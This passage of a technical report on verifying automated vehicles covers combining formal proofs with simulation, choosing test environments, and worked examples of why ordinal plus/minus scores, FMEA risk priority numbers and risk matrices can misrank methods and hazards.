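One of their examples is a rule from the British Highway Code: "Do not cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough". They express the gap in a formal language as

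safe gap = free space on the road AND length of the space ≥ size of the car

and plan to use model checking to prove that the software always waits for a safe gap. For simulation, they turn such rules into assertions, which are conditions that a program checks automatically in the recorded data. Some must hold throughout a run, and others at, before or after a particular moment. When a car turns left, for instance, the program can check whether it signalled in time and stayed behind a cyclist on the approach.

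Suppose an engineer reads the formula literally, as a statement about the car's physical length. A 5-metre car waits at a junction while another, 20 metres away, approaches at 50 km/h. The gap is longer than the waiting car, so the formula allows it to go and the proof succeeds. But the car needs 4 seconds to cross and the other arrives after 1.4 seconds, so they crash in the simulation.

After the disagreement, the engineer returns to the model, whose definition of a gap leaves out time. If crossing takes 4 seconds, the gap must be at least about 56 metres, the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h. If a track test shows that crossing takes 5 seconds on a wet road, the minimum rises to about 69 metres. Schwammberger and colleagues plan to add timing to their model later.

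When a proof and a simulation disagree, the proof may rest on a false assumption, the simulator may contain an error, or the two may cover slightly different requirements. Engineers can look for the cause by replacing one part at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this when they gave their model car's planner exact obstacle positions and so traced the car's failures to obstacle detection.

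Agreement can also be weak or strong evidence. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish results that are merely consistent from results that survive a serious attempt to disprove them. A thousand simulated crossings in light traffic would add little to a proof. If the proof assumes that nobody drives faster than 60 km/h, runs at 59, 61 and 80 km/h are more useful because they show what happens when the assumption fails. Testers can also look for situations where two proven rules require different actions.

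The approach is promising because it uses each method to choose better tests for the others, but the paper presents a plan without results. In the earlier robot handover study that Farrell and colleagues describe, researchers used each of the three methods to correct the models and requirements of the other two. It is unclear whether combining the methods finds more defects than spending the same hours on one.

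### Choosing an environment for each test

A team can't run every scenario in every environment, even if it wants to check its methods against each other. SUNRISE, a European project cited in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), worked on a safety assurance framework for automated vehicles in which teams allocate each test to a suitable environment. A simple way to do this is to list the parts that must be real for the result to be valid, exclude the environments that lack them and choose the cheapest of those left.

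| Test | What must be real | Cheapest suitable environment |
|---|---|---|
| The planner responds to a car cutting in | The planning code | Software in the loop |
| A camera message arrives 0.2 seconds late | The code and the control unit | Hardware in the loop |
| The car stops on a wet road | Tyres, brakes and road surface | Track |
| The camera detects a dark coat at dusk | Camera, coat and light | Track, at dusk |

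A team may also need to run a more expensive test because of the result of a cheap one. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 emergency stops in front of an obstacle on a dry road, and comparisons with a real car show that the simulated stopping point is wrong by at most 0.5 metres. If the simulated car stops 4 metres from the obstacle, the team can accept the result. If it stops 0.3 metres away, the real car might hit the obstacle, so the team should repeat the test on a track.

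If 40 of the 1,000 results are this close, and the track costs the same as in Fremont and colleagues' study (32 person-hours to set up and 1.3 per run), the comparison is

all tests on the track: 32 + 1,000 × 1.3 = 1,332 person-hours

close results only: 32 + 40 × 1.3 = 84 person-hours

The saving depends on the 0.5-metre limit, which applies only to conditions like those in the comparison. On a wet road the error could be larger, so the team would need new measurements before accepting any of the simulated results.

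The rule also works only for small errors. If the simulator makes an obstacle too easy to detect, the simulated car may stop 4 metres short while the real car doesn't brake at all. To look for such errors, the team could repeat on the track a random 50 of the 960 clear passes, which would raise the total to 149 person-hours. If the real car passed all 50, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the clear passes would fail on the track. More than 50 of the 960 could still fail, so a sample of this size can reveal a common simulator error but not a rare one.

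## What plus and minus scores can and cannot show

Plus, zero and minus grades, such as those Ebert and Weyrich gave ten methods in a 2019 table, can put methods in order on one criterion but don't show how far apart they are. A ranking that combines several criteria usually depends on those distances, which nobody has measured. Teams may still turn to such a table because many lack the time and data to work out what each test costs.

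### Ordinal scales

An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. Second place in a race, for example, doesn't show whether the runner lost by a tenth of a second or by ten minutes. Addition needs an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, as Quality Digest explains. Multiplication also needs a true zero. Twenty metres is twice as far as ten, but 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

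Plus, zero and minus form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the grades but not the distances between them. The zero that simulation received for coverage could be almost as good as a plus or barely better than a minus. One team might therefore convert plus, zero and minus to 1, 0.8 and 0, and another to 1, 0.2 and 0. Both conversions are consistent with the table, so a conclusion follows from the grades only if it holds under both.

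### Adding up the 2019 scores

Ebert and Weyrich don't total their grades, but a reader choosing a few of the ten methods may well add them up. The reader could count a minus as 0, a plus as 1 and a zero as some value *a* between 0 and 1.

| Method | Total | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent validation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Function tests, integration tests, negative requirements, FMEA and FTA, experiments (each) | 2 + *a* | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
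| Brute-force real-world driving | 1 + *a* | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Simulation | 3*a* | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Fault injection, penetration testing (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *a* = 0.2, simulation ranks last of the ten methods. At 0.5 it ties with driving, and at 0.8 it is seventh, ahead of driving, fault injection and penetration testing. The order of the grades is the same in all three columns. Averaging has the same problem, because it only divides each total by three. Even choosing 0.5 assumes that a zero lies exactly halfway between a minus and a plus.

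The top six places don't depend on *a*, but they do depend on the assumption that a plus counts the same in every column. If a team with little money counts efficiency four times, penetration testing scores 4 and experiments score 2.8 at *a* = 0.2. When every column counts once, experiments lead by 2.2 to 1. The counts of limitations in the VALU3S project have a similar weakness.

### Ranking without arithmetic

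A team can avoid assigning numbers to the grades by dropping any method if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule uses only the order of the grades, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. But in the 2019 table, intelligent validation has three pluses, so the rule eliminates all nine other methods.

Suppose the team distrusts those three pluses and leaves intelligent validation out. Function testing then eliminates four of the remaining methods:

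| Method | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function test | 0 | + | + |
| Simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brute-force real-world driving | 0 | + | − |
| Fault injection | − | + | − |
| Penetration testing and fuzzing | − | − | + |

A team that followed this rule could put a self-driving car on sale without having simulated it, driven it in traffic or tried to break into it.

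The outcome also depends on which of the two 2019 articles the team reads. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* gives function testing a zero for effectiveness, so function testing no longer eliminates driving. Instead, integration testing eliminates both driving and function testing.

The rule makes sense for substitutes, such as two simulators that do the same job. Testing methods find different defects, so they aren't substitutes. Suppose a drone has 40 faults in how it responds to commands and 5 security holes. Function testing finds 24 of the command faults in 48 hours, and penetration testing finds 4 of the security holes in 20 hours. Function testing is more effective (it finds 24 of the 45 defects, against 4) and more efficient (0.5 defects an hour, against 0.2). But if the team drops penetration testing, all five security holes remain.

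In the 2021 InfoQ version of their article, Ebert and Weyrich write that each method is effective or efficient in some contexts. One row of grades can't show these differences between contexts.

### The risk priority number

The risk number in an FMEA comes from a similar calculation. Its full name is the risk priority number, or RPN, and it is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection (where 10 means that tests are least likely to catch the failure). Engineers treat failures with higher numbers as riskier. Suppose a car has these two:

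| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail at speed | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The parking sensor beeps for no reason | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

The beeping ranks above the brake failure. To see how misleading this can be, suppose the brake fault occurs in one car in 100,000, tests miss 10% of the cases, and each missed case does $5 million of harm. The sensor fault occurs in one car in 1,000, tests miss 20%, and each missed case costs $100. The expected harm is

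brakes: 0.00001 × 0.10 × $5,000,000 = $5 per car

parking sensor: 0.001 × 0.20 × $100 = $0.02 per car

The brake failure does 250 times as much harm on average. The RPN ranks it lower because a severity of 9 counts as only three times a severity of 3, when the harm is 50,000 times as great.

Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, calls the method seriously flawed. One objection is that it treats ordinal ranks as quantities. The others are easy to reproduce with a few multiplications:

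- The scale has gaps. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three ratings, and none of them lies between 900 and 1,000.
- Very different failures can get the same number. If the detection rating of the brake failure rises from 3 to 4, its RPN is 72, the same as for the beeping.
- Small changes have uneven effects. One more point for detection adds 2 to the RPN when the other ratings are 1 and 2, but 100 when both are 10.

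According to Quality Digest (2020), the old procedure required engineers to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, so a team that followed the rules would not have ignored the brakes. But the need for this exception shows that the RPN doesn't work for the most serious failures.

In June 2019, the US industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which engineers look up in a table. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. AIAG (2019) describes FMEA as the most common risk analysis method in the car industry, so the change affects many suppliers. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for FMEA, also introduces action priority.

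The handbook also revised the ratings. Until then, suppliers that sold to both European and North American car makers had to use two sets of rating tables, which sometimes caused confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. A supplier could therefore have had two risk numbers for the same failure in the same part.

Action priority still rests on judgment, since a committee had to decide which combinations of ratings count as high. Its advantage over multiplying the ratings is that the committee made these decisions openly, instead of letting priorities follow unintentionally from the arithmetic.

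Other approaches use even fewer assumptions. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures directly from qualitative ratings, without arbitrarily converting them to numbers. PTC's software manual *Criticality Assessment Methods* describes a ranking by severity and probability of occurrence, in which failures share first place if no other failure outranks them. The brake failure is more severe and the beeping is more frequent, so both would come first. This is less decisive than comparing scores of 54 and 72, but it is correct, because the order of the ratings can't determine which failure should come first unless someone judges how much worse a crash is than a nuisance. This approach is safer for failures than for testing methods, because it only decides which failure to deal with first and doesn't remove any from the list.

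### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. It can put risks in the wrong order even though it involves no multiplication. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks end up in the same box.

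The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a company rates a hazard's yearly probability as "high" if it is above 50% and its loss as "high" if it is above $500,000. A hazard gets medium priority if one of the two is high, and low priority if neither is.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Priority | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
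| B | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The matrix gives the lowest priority to hazard A, which has by far the largest expected loss. It is wrong when comparing A with either B or C, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that these cases are quite common. Driving fits the pattern, since minor collisions are far more common than fatal ones. Testing methods may fit it too, because thorough methods tend to be expensive.

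Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He also objects that the only consequence table in Cox's article defines its grades badly. Better definitions would help with another of Cox's complaints, that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, but wouldn't prevent the error in the example, where the limits are exact.

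### Disagreement between tables

Published ratings of testing methods disagree too. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, score three groups of methods from 0 to 10 on ten aspects. The groups are formal methods, tests on sampled scenarios (mostly in simulation) and road tests. The order on four of the aspects is:

| Aspect | Formal methods | Sampled scenarios | Road tests |
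|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Savings in verification | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Savings when checking again after a change | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Realism | Worst | Middle | Best |

For scenario coverage, the survey rates sampled simulation above road tests because road tests rarely include near-collisions. Ebert and Weyrich give both methods a zero. Both sources rate road tests as more costly, so they differ only on coverage.

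Part of the difference may come from how each source defines its categories. Ebert and Weyrich list model checkers, which are a formal method, among the tools for simulation, so their single zero rating covers two groups that Zhao and colleagues rate differently. They also count a "comprehensive view" as a strength of real-world driving, while the survey treats realism as a separate aspect. The top rating for formal methods is also conditional, since they cover every scenario only in a suitable model, and their lowest realism score is for models.

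The figure's caption gives a reason for each ranking but no rule for turning it into a number, so the eleven possible scores are not necessarily more precise than three grades. Adding the ten scores would count much the same advantage of formal methods three times, because three aspects concern the cost of checking or rechecking a system. The total would also include industry adoption, which measures how common a method is rather than how good it is.

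Raters can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The effectiveness grades in Ebert and Weyrich's two articles can serve as an example. Seven of the ten match, which is 70%. One article has eight pluses, one zero and one minus, and the other has six pluses, three zeros and one minus. Chance agreement is therefore

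0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52

and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38. By a common rule of thumb this is only fair agreement, although both sets of grades come from the same two people. Ten grades are too few for a reliable estimate, but independent raters might well agree less.

### The case for scores

Plus and minus scores take little time to produce. If two people each spend two minutes per grade, they can complete a table of 30 grades in two person-hours. The four teams in NASA's rover experiment spent 384 person-hours on a single program, not counting their training or the work of planting the defects.

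A team can also score methods before it has any measurements. It has to plan its tests at the start of a project, when an experienced engineer's view that road tests will be slow to repeat is better than no information. Writing that view down as a score lets others challenge it. If one engineer gives fault injection a plus for coverage and another gives it a minus, they may find that they had different lists of faults in mind.

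These are good arguments for using grades to start a discussion or to notice obvious problems. For example, a team that updates its software every day can see from a minus for efficiency that it shouldn't plan to repeat that test after every update. The arguments don't support adding up the grades, and a table that takes little effort to make can still prove expensive if it leads a team to skip a method it needs. Cox advises companies to use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgments behind them, rather than abandon them. ISO 26262 also requires a team to justify its choice of methods.

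### Repairing a score table

The simplest fix is to define the grades. A plus for effectiveness could mean that a method finds more than 50% of the planted faults of a stated type, a zero 20% to 50%, and a minus less than 20%. Anyone could then check a grade by experiment. Functional testing of the rover software would get a zero at best, because the testers found at most five of the ten planted defects. Even well-defined grades lose information, since 51% and 95% both get a plus, so a team that knows the percentage should report it.

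Several people should grade the methods separately before discussing them, and the table should report how closely their grades agreed. At least some of the graders should have no stake in any of the methods.

Ranges can show how uncertain a result is. Judging by Fremont and colleagues' track tests, anywhere from about 25% to 90% of simulated failures are real, and a single plus or minus would hide that spread. Ranges also work for rankings. A reader could try every value of *a* between 0 and 1 in the 2019 table, instead of choosing one, and report that simulation ranks between seventh and tenth, at least if the three criteria have equal weight.

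None of these repairs shows whether two methods find the same defects. For that, the table needs a row for each type of defect. The 2022 table by Ebert and colleagues provides the material for this. Part of their table can be rearranged like this, where a dash means that they list the defect neither as a strength nor as a blind spot:

| Type of defect | Static analysis | Unit tests | Function tests | Integration tests | Security tests |
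|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code, such as buffer overflows | Finds | Finds | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Faults between software units | – | Misses | Finds | Finds | – |
| Hardware defects | – | – | Misses | – | Misses |
| Gaps in the requirements | Finds | – | – | – | Misses |

A team can read this table row by row. None of the five methods is listed as finding hardware defects, so the team should add a method that does, such as hardware-in-the-loop testing. Function and integration tests both find faults between software units, so they may overlap there. If the team dropped static analysis to save money, no other method in the table would check for gaps in the requirements.

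The entries still need evidence. The entry that security tests miss vulnerable code looks too strong, because Auterion's fuzz test, a security test, found a security bug in the code that reads a drone's messages. One experiment is enough to correct this entry, which would be impossible if it were an undefined minus.
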